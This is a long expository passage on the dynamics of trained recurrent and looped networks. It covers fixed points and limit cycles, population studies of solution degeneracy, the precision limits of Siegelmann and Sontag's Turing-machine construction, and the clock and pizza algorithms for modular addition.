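A model can also settle at one input and circle at a slightly different one. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) trained 15 tiny looped models to decide whether a number h was positive or negative, and to remember the decision if h disappeared. All 15 reached 100% accuracy, and training penalised states that kept moving. With h near zero, many models had two stable points, one for each decision. Kim then increased h and followed the stable point for the wrong decision.

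In some models this point merged with a saddle and vanished, leaving a ghost like the one in Sussillo and Barak's example. In both cases, getting past the ghost takes ten times as long when h is 100 times closer to the threshold. Fixed-point analysis works well for these models. Local derivatives at the fixed point predicted the times to within a few percent, and also predicted the share of problems still unsolved after a given number of loops. At ten times the number of loops that the easiest problems needed, the predicted share was 1%, and Kim measured between 0.7% and 1.1%.

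In another model, the fixed point for the wrong decision became unstable at h = 0.0386 instead of vanishing, and nearby states began to circle it about once every 42 loops. They escaped to the right decision only when h reached about 0.05. Between those values, they kept circling without settling, and the formula for the other models did not apply.

A single fixed-point search at h = 0 would not reliably have predicted which of these would happen. The two kinds of model overlapped in how much rotation their Jacobians had. The linear part of the update didn't help either. Kim had set its largest eigenvalue to 0.90 in every model, but the full Jacobian could still reach or cross the limit of stability. The remedy is to follow each fixed point and its eigenvalues as the input changes, which is easy when the input is one number but much harder when it is a page of text.

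### Oscillations that do useful work

Park and Rusch studied two looped models built for puzzles, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Near a solution, the first model's state jumps from side to side and the second's spirals inwards. Park and Rusch asked whether these oscillations delay the rest of the state.

The mechanism they propose is another effect of one-way coupling, as in the two-unit example. Let u be the oscillating part of the state and e another part that u drives:

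u(t+1) = −0.95u(t), e(t+1) = 0.4e(t) + u(t).

If u is removed, e falls to 1% of its starting value in about five steps. Otherwise, e keeps oscillating for as long as u does, and u takes about 90 steps to fall to 1% of its own starting value. Halving u at the start saves only about 14 of those steps.

Park and Rusch tested this in the real models. Once the state was close to a solution, they halved or removed only the oscillating part and let the original network continue. The linear approximation closely predicted how the rest of the state responded and how many steps the change saved. Removing the oscillation from the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model did not change its answer. They looked mainly at cases where the oscillating mode was the slowest, so the test shows that such modes can cause delays but not how often they do.

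Suppressing the oscillation earlier, before the answer had stabilised, made the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model worse at its task. The oscillation therefore seems to help the model find the solution, even though it only delays convergence once the state is nearby. Linearising around the solution describes this delay accurately but can't explain how the oscillation helps earlier, because the state is then still outside the region where the approximation holds.

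Park and Rusch responded with a new design in which part of the state can rotate without affecting the answer. The state can rotate forever after the answer has settled, so the model may have no fixed point in the usual sense. An ordinary search for fixed points would miss that the answer has settled, but the rotation becomes a fixed point if all rotated copies of a state are treated as the same state.

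Asking what different parts of the state represent can also help explain a network that solves puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes to target squares, and explained it through channels in its state that carry planned paths. Once we know what these channels carry, we can read the network's candidate route from them, which we couldn't do from a list of fixed points and eigenvalues.

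## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same mechanism?

Most of the analyses so far explain only one or a few trained networks. If a different random initialization would have produced a different mechanism, we learn how the network we analyzed works but little about the task. The result of comparing a trained network with a hand-built one would also depend on which trained network we picked.

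### Thousands of networks on three tasks

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the 2019 population study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They trained networks on the three-bit flip-flop, on producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and on adding up one of two noisy inputs depending on context. They combined four architectures (vanilla, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), two nonlinear functions (tanh and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, which made 96 configurations. They trained each configuration from 30 random starts, or 2,880 networks per task, but left LSTMs with ReLU out of the sine-wave analysis because these trained poorly.

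They first compared the geometry of the activity by giving two networks the same inputs and looking for the linear transformations that made the two sets of states correlate as strongly as possible. On all three tasks, the networks grouped by architecture and by nonlinear function. An LSTM's states, for example, tended to resemble another LSTM's more than a vanilla network's.

The second comparison ignores the shape of the activity and uses only the graph of where the state goes from near each fixed point. As a table, the graph for the one-bit tanh memory with w = 2 looks like this:

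| Start near | Share ending at −1.915 | Share ending at 0 | Share ending at 1.915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.915 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 1.915 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The distance between two networks is the square root of the summed squared differences between their tables. If 60% of the starts near the saddle in another network went up and 40% went down, its distance from this one would be about 0.14. The calculation doesn't use the positions of the fixed points, so stretching or bending the state space doesn't change the distance. Matching rows must describe corresponding fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues sorted each network's fixed points by the network's output at each one.

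By this measure, flip-flop networks of all architectures were very similar. But two tables can only be compared if they are the same size, so the researchers discarded the networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, which were less than 10% of the population. The agreement among the rest is still impressive, but the study doesn't show whether the discarded networks worked differently. The measure couldn't compare the two hand-built flip-flops either, because they have 27 and 125 fixed points, although both store the same eight memories. The count also depends on the search for fixed points, and missing a saddle can exclude a network or hide a difference.

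The networks were less alike on the context-dependent integration task. All architectures had approximate line attractors, and the graphs for this task linked each fixed point to its nearest neighbours. These graphs grouped by nonlinear function but not strongly by architecture. The linearised dynamics also differed. Vanilla networks added up the input along a single mode with an eigenvalue of about 1, while gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several modes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard these as essentially one strategy. That seems fair as a description of how the output arises, but disabling one mode would presumably do much more damage to a vanilla network than to a gated one.

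### Different mechanisms from the same training

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, reached a very different conclusion using other tasks. Their smallest network has two tanh units and four weights. Its state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time, and its state at other times doesn't affect training. Training from 10,000 random initializations produced several kinds of solution. One had a stable fixed point near the target, another had a limit cycle passing near it, and a third sent the state through the target on its way to zero.

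A linear version with only two steps, which Turner and colleagues also analyse, shows how this is possible. The update is x(t+1) = Wx(t), and the state must go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps. Here are three solutions:

| Rows of W | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | stays there |
| (0, 0) and (2, ½) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, ½) | decays to zero |
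| (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | circles forever |

All three matrices in the table have zero error. Every perfect solution has rows (a, −a²s) and (1/s, s − a), where a can be any number and s any number except zero. The three matrices all have a positive s, so we could gradually turn any of them into any other without the error rising above zero. Solutions with a negative s form a separate set, because s cannot pass through zero. In the tanh network, Turner and colleagues found that some solutions formed a continuous band along which the type of dynamics changes, while others formed isolated groups. The starting weights therefore largely determined which solution training reached.

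Larger networks trained on the same task also learned different mechanisms. Turner and colleagues trained 400 vanilla networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three tasks. In one task, interval reproduction, the network receives two pulses and has to respond after the second with the same delay that separated them. In one network, the second pulse sent the state into a separate region, where it timed the response. In another, the state followed a single path after the first pulse, and the second pulse moved it back to an earlier point on that path. Both networks worked well on the training intervals, which were 20 to 50 steps long. But when the second pulse came too late, the network with the single path responded before the pulse arrived, because the path leads to a response even without a second pulse.

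Timing tasks depend on motion that never settles, so a graph of fixed points would miss most of the mechanism. Turner and colleagues instead grouped states that have the same output and the same past and future under the task's inputs, then drew arrows to show where the state goes by itself or after a pulse. The 400 vanilla networks trained on interval reproduction produced only a few such graphs, and the four most common accounted for 93% of the networks. Training from a random initialization therefore leads to one of a few mechanisms. How often each mechanism occurs also depends on the architecture, since one type never appeared in these networks but was the most common among GRUs.

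Several studies have found similar variety in short-term memory. In one of Turner and colleagues' tasks, the network must store the size of a pulse and compare it with a later one. Some networks stored the size at slow points. In others, activity circled during the delay, on a different cycle for each size. These networks still answered correctly, even though the next pulse could arrive at any point in the cycle. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a memory held by activity that slows down during the delay but eventually joins a limit cycle.

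*Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) sorts trained networks into four types. In the first, memory and response each have their own fixed point. In the second, both lie along a slow manifold that belongs to a single fixed point. The third uses a limit cycle, and the fourth combines a limit cycle with a stable fixed point. Networks with separate fixed points fail when noise pushes them into the wrong basin of attraction, while those with a slow manifold fail by drifting off the part that holds the correct memory.

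Small changes to training can also change the mechanism. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) finds that networks that respond after a delay use either slow points or limit cycles, depending on the task and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Extending the trial beyond the response could change which of the two a network learned.

### What makes solutions converge?

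The 2019 and 2021 studies are consistent with each other. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on context-dependent integration and, like the 2019 study, found only differences of degree. How much the networks vary therefore depends on the task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the 2019 tasks produced more uniform networks because those tasks require an informative output at every moment, whereas a timing or comparison task requires one only at the end of the trial.

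This can't be the full explanation. The networks that Yamaguti and Nakamura trained in 2026 had to sustain a rhythm for about four seconds at a time, yet how they switched between rhythms varied across the 20 training runs. Sometimes a different set of units became active. In other cases, the average activity shifted towards a different unstable fixed point, or the timing between units changed so that one frequency cancelled out in the average. The error measured only how much of the output's power lay in the correct frequency band, so the shape and size of the wave could vary. The deciding factor may be how tightly the task constrains the path of the state, which requiring a specific output at every step is one way to do.

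Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the question systematically with 3,400 networks and four tasks. Solution degeneracy is their term for differences between networks that solve the same task equally well. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training all networks on a task at about the same error. They then measured degeneracy at three levels:

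- behaviour: how much the networks' errors vary when the trial, or its delay, is twice as long as in training;
- dynamics: the average distance between pairs of networks in how their states evolve over time;
- weights: the average difference between two weight matrices after relabelling the units to match them as well as possible.

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding independent input and output channels. On all four tasks, this made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. Their behaviour on longer trials also became more alike. On the pulse-comparison task, lengthening the delay had the same effects, as did requiring the network to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. The results for dynamics support Cao and Yamins's earlier prediction, called the Contravariance Principle, that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. Enlarging the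 networks made their dynamics, weights and behaviour more alike, as did adding penalties on their structure.

The results for weights are harder to interpret, because the measure counts some differences that don't affect what the network does. In a tanh network, we can reverse the sign of one unit's activity, along with the weights connecting it to other units, to the network's inputs and to its output, without changing the network's behaviour. If two units excite each other with weight 1, reversing one of them gives two units that inhibit each other with weight 1. Relabelling the units can't undo this change, so the measure puts the two equivalent networks 2.83 apart, which is twice the norm of either weight matrix. The distance also depends on the size of the weights, and doubling all the weights in both networks doubles it. If harder tasks lead to larger weights, that alone could explain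 some of the increase in degeneracy.

### Mechanisms that ordinary training misses

Even if every trained network uses the same mechanism, the task may still have other solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes forty networks trained in the standard way on context-dependent integration, ten at each of four scales of starting weights. All forty learned the familiar line attractors. The researchers then trained a new network with an extra penalty for resembling one of the forty.

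The penalty measured how well a linear formula could reconstruct the old network's activity from the new one's. It excluded the activity that directly drives the output, because both networks have to produce the same output. The direction of the comparison matters because, if the penalty had measured how well the old activity predicts the new, the new network could have kept a copy of the old mechanism and lowered the penalty by adding large amounts of irrelevant activity.

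The penalised network used oscillations to add up its input. Its fixed points were unstable, and its state did not rest on them to store the total. On the three-bit flip-flop, a penalised network had no fixed points that stabilised the output states. Another network, penalised for resembling both earlier ones, had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none was stable. On a task that requires remembering an angle, standard networks stored the angle on a ring of fixed points, while the alternative network's state kept rotating in a way that preserved the order of the angles.

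The alternatives usually performed worse than standard networks under the training conditions, and the flip-flop outputs had small imperfections. But under heavy noise, the second alternative did moderately better than the standard networks on the flip-flop and integration tasks. Two alternatives per task are too few to tell how common such advantages are.

Gradient training can reach such mechanisms, since it also produced these networks, but it did so only after the researchers changed the error measure. This matters for anyone who uses trained networks to generate hypotheses about the brain. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan and colleagues compared trained networks with neural recordings. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* reports that those trained networks occupied only one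 part of the range of solutions compatible with the data. Training more networks in the same way would therefore not necessarily reveal the mechanism an animal uses.

### Why training favours a lasting mode

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, explain the preference with a linear network:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + bu, y = c·x.

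The network receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Its output at all other times can be anything, so it doesn't have to hold the value during the delay. Without recurrent weights, for example, the activity shrinks by a factor of e^τ (about 148 for τ = 5), and the input weights can compensate by making the initial response larger by the same factor.

Feedback makes the task possible with much smaller weights. Suppose a single mode has feedback strength w and the output weights c have length 1. If b, c and the mode all point in the same direction, b must have length e^((1−w)τ). The sum of the squared recurrent and input weights is then

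w² + e^(2(1−w)τ).

For τ = 5, this sum is about 22,026 at w = 0, 149 at w = 0.5, 3.5 at w = 0.9 and 2 at w = 1. Values of w slightly above 1 would reduce the sum further, but the activity would grow without limit. Qian and Pehlevan prove that for delays longer than one unit of time, no stable network can have a sum below 2. The stable solution with the smallest sum therefore approaches w = 1, which is a line attractor.

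Starting gradient training from small random weights has a similar effect to explicitly minimising the weights. Early in training, b and c pull each other into the same direction, and the recurrent weights grow along it. The network then behaves like a single unit with three parameters, w, b and c. If b and c start equal, they remain equal, and training preserves w = ½τb². The longer the delay, the more the network depends on the recurrent weight.

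These equations also predict where training ends, which is usually not at a line attractor. For τ = 1, training stops at w ≈ 0.69, and the response to a pulse of size 1 falls from 1.37 to 1 during the delay. For τ = 5, training stops at w ≈ 1.15, and the response grows from 0.46 to 1 during the delay and to about 2.2 after another 5 units of time. Qian and Pehlevan obtain a line attractor for delays above 2 by preventing w from exceeding 1. With this limit, training ends at w = b = c = 1, the solution with the smallest weights (the minimum-norm solution). Gradient training therefore produces the preference for a single direction, but the exact balance between feedback and leak comes from the limit on w.

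Tanh networks don't need such a limit, because tanh stops the growth. At w = 1.15, a tanh unit stores one bit, with attractors at about ±0.68. Qian and Pehlevan trained tanh networks to remember either +1 or −1, and the networks optimised mainly for small weights stored the two values at separate stable fixed points.

A penalty on activity instead of weights favours a very different solution, in which the pulse grows as it passes through a chain of patterns and reaches the output at the response time. The total squared activity can be as low as about πτ/N for N units, or 0.16 for τ = 5 and N = 100. A line attractor that holds a value of 1 has a total of 5 during the delay alone. The chain needs large, precisely arranged weights and amplifies noise. Qian and Pehlevan show that the activity multiplied by the noise sensitivity is at least τ². In this example, noise that produces an output variance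 of 5 in the line attractor produces a variance of at least 159 in the chain.

In the tanh networks, the solutions with stable fixed points disappeared once the penalty on activity became strong enough relative to the penalty on weights. Fixed-point memories are therefore favoured by a particular balance of penalties, and the balance may be different in a brain that has to save energy on activity. But the algebra covers only the recall of a single value, so it doesn't explain why training on the timing tasks leads to several different mechanisms.

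### What counts as the same mechanism?

Two networks can share all their fixed points and still have different weights. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (Biswas and Fitzgerald, 2020) calculates which weights are compatible with a given set of steady responses. In its introductory example, a unit with output max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) must respond with 1 to the input (1, 1) and with 0 to (1, −1). The first condition requires w₁ + w₂ = 1 and the second requires w₁ ≤ w₂, so (½, ½), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) all work. In every solution w₂ is at least ½, while w₁ can be positive, negative or zero. The fixed points of a recurrent network constrain each unit's incoming weights separately in the same way, so networks with very different weights may still have certain connections in common.

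Two networks with the same fixed points can also differ in whether those points are stable. Suppose a unit that feeds back onto itself must have a fixed point at 1 when its input is 1. Its feedback and input weights must then add up to 1. The point is stable if both weights are 0.5, but unstable if the feedback weight is 2 and the input weight is −1.

Geometry is a poor guide to the mechanism, at least by the measure Maheswaranathan and colleagues used in 2019. On context-dependent integration, they found that trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks. The measure was more sensitive to the type of unit than to whether the network could do the task.

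The graph of fixed points shows how memories connect but not how far apart the points are. One-bit memories with w = 2 and w = 1.2 have the same graph, but their attractors lie at ±1.915 and about ±0.79. A sudden push of 1 towards zero therefore flips the bit when w = 1.2 but not when w = 2.

Networks that respond the same way to the training inputs can still respond differently to others, as the interval networks do. Turner and colleagues therefore count two solutions as different if they differ qualitatively in either their activity during the task or their responses to unfamiliar inputs.

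A claim that networks learn the same mechanism needs to specify the level of description and the range of conditions it covers. For the three-bit flip-flop, ordinary training gives more than 90% of networks nearly the same fixed-point graph when the inputs are switched off. Even that claim would be too strong for interval reproduction, where networks fall into more than one common type, and we would have to identify a network's type before comparing it with a hand-built design.

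## What does a hand-built network prove?

A hand-built network that solves a task proves that suitable weights exist. People often read more into it, so it helps to separate five claims:

1. The architecture can represent a solution, meaning that some choice of weights solves the task.
2. The solution survives noise and finite precision.
3. The solution is a minimum of the training objective, so no small change to the weights would lower the objective.
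4. Gradient training reaches the solution from the usual random starting weights.
5. A particular trained network uses the solution.

The one-bit memory with w = 2 establishes the first claim for a network of one tanh unit. It also supports the second, because small pushes don't flip the bit. But we chose w = 2 by hand, so the example doesn't show which weights training would produce, or how a trained network of 100 units stores its bit. By contrast, if a trained network uses a mechanism, we know that its architecture can represent that mechanism and that training has reached it at least once.

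### A Turing machine in a fixed number of units

The most famous hand-built recurrent network shows how much the first two claims can differ. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, and it can run any computer program.

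The tape can grow without limit but the number of units is fixed, so the network has to store the tape in the values of its units. Siegelmann and Sontag first cut the tape in two at the machine's current position. Each half becomes a stack, a list in which only the top item can be read, added or removed. Moving one place to the right takes a symbol off the right-hand stack and puts one on the left-hand stack.

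They then pack each stack into a single number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4. A stored 0 becomes the digit 1, and a stored 1 becomes the digit 3. A stack that reads 1, 0, 1 from the top down becomes

q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64 = 0.859375.

The units use the function σ, which turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1, and leaves everything in between unchanged. With it, every stack operation takes only a little arithmetic:

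| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 0.859375 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) | 1 |
| Remove the top symbol s | 4q − 2s − 1 | 0.4375 |
| Add a 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 0.46484375 |
| Add a 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 0.96484375 |
| Check for any symbols | σ(4q) | 1 |

After the first removal, the stack's value is 0.4375 and its top symbol is 0. Removing that symbol leaves 0.75, which encodes a stack whose top symbol is 1. Removing this last symbol leaves 0, the code for an empty stack.

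The code skips the digits 0 and 2 to leave a gap between stacks with 0 on top, whose codes are below ½, and stacks with 1 on top, whose codes are at least ¾. The reading formula rises from 0 to 1 within that gap, so it gives an exact answer for every stack. In ordinary binary, numbers of the form 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close, so no continuous function could reliably tell their first digits apart.

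The other units apply the machine's rules. Siegelmann and Sontag calculate that 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program it receives, using about four network steps per machine step.

Now suppose that the network rounds every value to two decimal places. The code 0.859375 becomes 0.86, and three removals give 0.44, 0.76 and 0.04. All three symbols still come out correctly, but the check for remaining symbols then returns 0.16 instead of the 0 expected for an empty stack. The longer stack 1, 0, 1, 0 has the code 0.86328125, which also rounds to 0.86, so the network can no longer distinguish the two stacks.

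Adding decimal places only postpones the problem, because each removal multiplies any error by 4. An error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten removals. The 64-bit numbers that most scientific software uses have 53 significant binary digits, and each symbol needs two, so a stack of 26 symbols always fits and one of 27 may not. The precision has to grow in proportion to the length of tape in use, as Bates (2026) notes in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, which describes software that builds such networks from a machine's rules.

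Textbooks therefore qualify the theorem. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) assumes infinite precision, and *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) warns that packing a whole tape into one unit soon exceeds what hardware can store. The construction proves that the architecture can represent any Turing machine given infinite precision, but on a real computer the same 1,058 units have only finitely many states.

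The weakness comes from this particular encoding. Some hand-built networks, such as the cube-shaped flip-flop, are robust. Bates's software also builds a transformer that stores each position on the tape as separate binary digits and works at a fixed precision.

### Why a working design need not be what training finds

If a hand-built network has zero error on the training data, its weights minimise that error. However, training often minimises the error plus a penalty on large weights, and the hand-built weights may not minimise that sum. Suppose that the linear unit x(t+1) = wx(t) starts at 1 and must still output 1 after ten steps. At w = 1 the squared error, (1 − w¹⁰)², is zero. If we add a penalty of 0.01w², reducing w slightly below 1 lowers the penalty more than it raises the error, so the minimum moves to about w = 0.9999. That unit passes the ten-step test, but it loses half of its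 stored value in about 6,900 steps, whereas the hand-built unit with w = 1 would hold it forever.

The same argument applies to any exact solution with nonzero weights, as long as the squared error is smooth and every weight is penalized. Here the nearest minimum is close to the design and almost as good, but that isn't always the case. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes a hand-built counting network that is correct for sequences of any length but scores worse on the usual objectives than less accurate networks.

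Training may not reach even a true minimum. In Turner and colleagues' two-step task, for example, training can't cross between the two sets of perfect solutions without the error rising. The stack code looks especially hard to reach because its weights have to match one another. If we remove symbols with a factor of 3.9 instead of 4, the stack 1, 0, 1 reads as 1, 0, 0. Lan and colleagues think standard gradient methods would probably never find weights this specific, though this is a judgement, not an experimental result. An easier question is whether a network that starts with the built weights would keep them during further training, which Bates leaves for future work.

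The last claim, that a particular trained network uses the solution, requires what the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver calls a how-actually model, which describes the parts and activities that really do produce a phenomenon. A how-possibly model describes only how some set of parts could be organised to produce it. Between the two, Craver places how-plausibly models, which fit what we already know about the parts.

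A hand-built network's design explains how that network produces its behaviour (a how-actually explanation), but only how a trained network might produce the same behaviour (a how-possibly explanation). The trained network more plausibly uses the same mechanism if the design tolerates noise or lies near a minimum of the objective, but confirming this requires evidence from inside the trained network.

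### What a single example can settle

A single hand-built network can disprove the claim that no network of its kind can do a task. Before 1992, Pollack had built a network that could simulate any Turing machine, but its units multiplied their inputs together, and he conjectured that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag's network refutes the conjecture because it can also simulate any Turing machine, and its units only add weighted inputs and apply σ.

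Multiplication seems necessary because the network has to choose between operations. Let c be 1 if it should remove the top symbol s and 0 if it should leave the stack alone. The obvious formula multiplies each option by c or by 1 − c. Siegelmann and Sontag use

q(t+1) = σ(4q − 2s + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)

instead. If c = 0, the first term is negative inside σ and disappears, which leaves q. If c = 1, the second term disappears and the first becomes 4q − 2s − 1, the formula for removal. A large negative number switches off the unwanted option, so no multiplication is needed.

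Their example also shows a limit of fixed-point analysis. No algorithm can decide, for every network of this kind and every starting state, whether the state will ever reach a fixed point. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible. This limit matters less in practice, because it depends on exact arithmetic with unlimited precision and doesn't rule out methods that work for most trained networks.

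A design is also useful before we know whether it is right, because it makes predictions we can test. For example, the flip-flop cube predicts a specific number of saddles. Sussillo and Barak counted a different number in their network, which showed that it was not equivalent to the cube.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-known example of trained networks using alternatives to a proposed design comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Most of these networks are small transformers rather than recurrent networks, but they raise the same question about how designs relate to learned mechanisms.

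On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. One can calculate this by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock at 90°, which add up to 390°, or 30°, the position of one o'clock. A network that stores each angle as a point on a circle has to multiply coordinates to do this, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Researchers had reported this "clock" algorithm in trained transformers, which can multiply using attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes.

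Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and described a second algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle and doubles its angle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint for 10 and 3 lies close to the centre in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of the correct answer, 1. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, the midpoint lies at 195°, and doubling gives 390°, which is the same as 30°. Midpoints for the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and these lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

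This algorithm needs only absolute values, not products of its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. A layer of ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The algorithm's weakness is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, so on a 12-hour clock, 12 + 6 and 1 + 7 have the same midpoint but different answers. The trained networks compensated by using several circles, with the numbers arranged in a different order on each. A pizza network answered 32.8% of problems correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

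The two algorithms make different predictions about the score that the network gives to each possible answer c:

- clock: cos(k(a + b − c));
- pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here k sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed at a constant value. In the constant-attention network, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between a and b. The dependence was much weaker in the standard network. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

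They then varied the strength of attention gradually between these two extremes. Networks looked like clocks above a certain strength and like pizzas below it. Wider networks needed stronger attention to look like clocks. All of the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy on held-out problems, so accuracy alone could not distinguish the two kinds.

These results support the main objection to hand-built networks, that designers choose what is easy to describe. Someone designing a network for clock arithmetic would probably think of adding angles, and few people would think of averaging points and doubling the angle of the result. Zhong and colleagues also wrote out a simple pizza circuit based on the formula with two absolute values, but their trained network used a more complicated version. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed that one layer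 doubles the angle by listing the layer's output for every possible input, which left open how the layer does this.

Researchers who analyse trained networks can have the same preference. In the 2023 study, only 34% of one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular structure. Zhong and colleagues left the others for future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless lists their study among those in which networks settle into a circle, and calls this outcome a robust regularity.

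### Are they really two algorithms?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes the contrast between the clock and the pizza, arguing that both kinds of network carry out the same, more general procedure. For example, one group of neurons in a pizza network responds to numbers spaced about 59/15, or roughly 4, apart, which narrows the answer down to about every fourth number. Other groups have different spacings, and together the groups single out one answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, in which the remainders after division by 5 and by 7 determine a number below 35.

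Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks don't use the clock at all. Earlier studies had found that the total input to a first-layer neuron is well approximated by cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ′), where α and β are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and φ′ are constants belonging to that neuron. If the two constants are equal, the sum becomes

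(cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ.

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so every neuron in the group, whatever its value of φ, receives information only about the midpoint, which the pizza algorithm uses. If the constants are independent, the neurons together receive both original points. The clock algorithm requires the point at angle α + β, which the neurons do not receive in either case.

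To see whether real networks meet these conditions, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of them and found the pair of numbers that excited each neuron most. With either kind of attention, most neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, as expected if the constants are equal. The researchers also examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In a group of neurons from each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs, and the inputs formed the pizza's disc in both networks.

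This is good evidence that the two networks feed their neurons nearly the same information. But the networks still score differently, and the neurons fit the formula only approximately, so whether there are two algorithms depends partly on how finely we describe them. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the neurons, though, the clock was a how-possibly explanation that researchers had accepted as a how-actually one. The clock gave correct answers and matched the circles inside the networks, but the pizza algorithm uses the same circles.

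### Why a theorem about every solution is different

An example shows that at least one solution has some property. The argument about the neurons' constants, by contrast, covers every network that meets its conditions, including networks that nobody has trained yet. In the one-bit memory, the unit with w = 2 is an example, and we can't infer from it alone whether a trained unit would have w = 1.5 or w = 0.3. But a tanh unit on its own can hold either of two values indefinitely, without input, only if w is above 1, whether a person or an algorithm chose the weight.

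Casey's theorem about finite-state tasks is of this kind too, as are the necessary and sufficient conditions for a simple ReLU network to count, which El-Naggar and colleagues proved in 2023. Such results apply to learned networks without assuming that training finds any particular design.

A theorem applies to a trained network only if its conditions hold there. A unit that has to keep its bit only briefly can do so with w slightly below 1. Gradient training usually tests performance over a limited time, so theorems about exact solutions can fail to cover the networks it produces. The theorem about modular addition avoids this problem by making assumptions about the neurons themselves, which the researchers could then measure.

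### Choosing the dynamics of a large network

Some design methods produce both examples and general results. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020), Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues restrict the weights so that a large network has only a few effective variables. In the simplest case, the weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of units. The designer of a 1,000-unit network then chooses 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

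The network adds up the units' outputs, each multiplied by its own nⱼ, and sends the total back to each unit i in proportion to mᵢ. All of the feedback therefore lies along one pattern of activity, m, and the leak removes everything else. Without input, the state soon becomes κm, where the single number κ follows

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ).

If every mᵢ is 1 and every nᵢ is 2, this equation becomes dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh(κ), which is the same one-bit memory shared among any number of units.

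A designer can create other dynamics by varying the numbers. The sum combines many tanh curves with different heights and slopes, and a constant input to each unit shifts its curve sideways, so the total can approximate almost any curve. A weight matrix built from R such patterns has rank R and gives the network R variables. Beiran and colleagues prove that a network of rank R can approximate almost any R-dimensional dynamical system within a bounded region if it has enough populations, which are groups of units that each have their own statistics for m, n and the input.

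The reduction to a few variables also applies to trained networks with low-rank weights, because the derivation doesn't depend on how m and n were chosen. Beiran and colleagues also prove that a large network with only one population, where the neurons' numbers follow a single Gaussian distribution, can have at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. Such a network can't store the eight memories of the three-bit flip-flop in eight attractors unless training changes the statistics of its weights.

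Building one network this way proves much less about other networks. Suppose someone designs a low-rank network with a line attractor, and it reproduces an animal's choices. The method can produce almost any dynamics, so it could probably also have produced a network that makes the same choices through a different mechanism. The match is therefore not evidence that the animal uses a line attractor.

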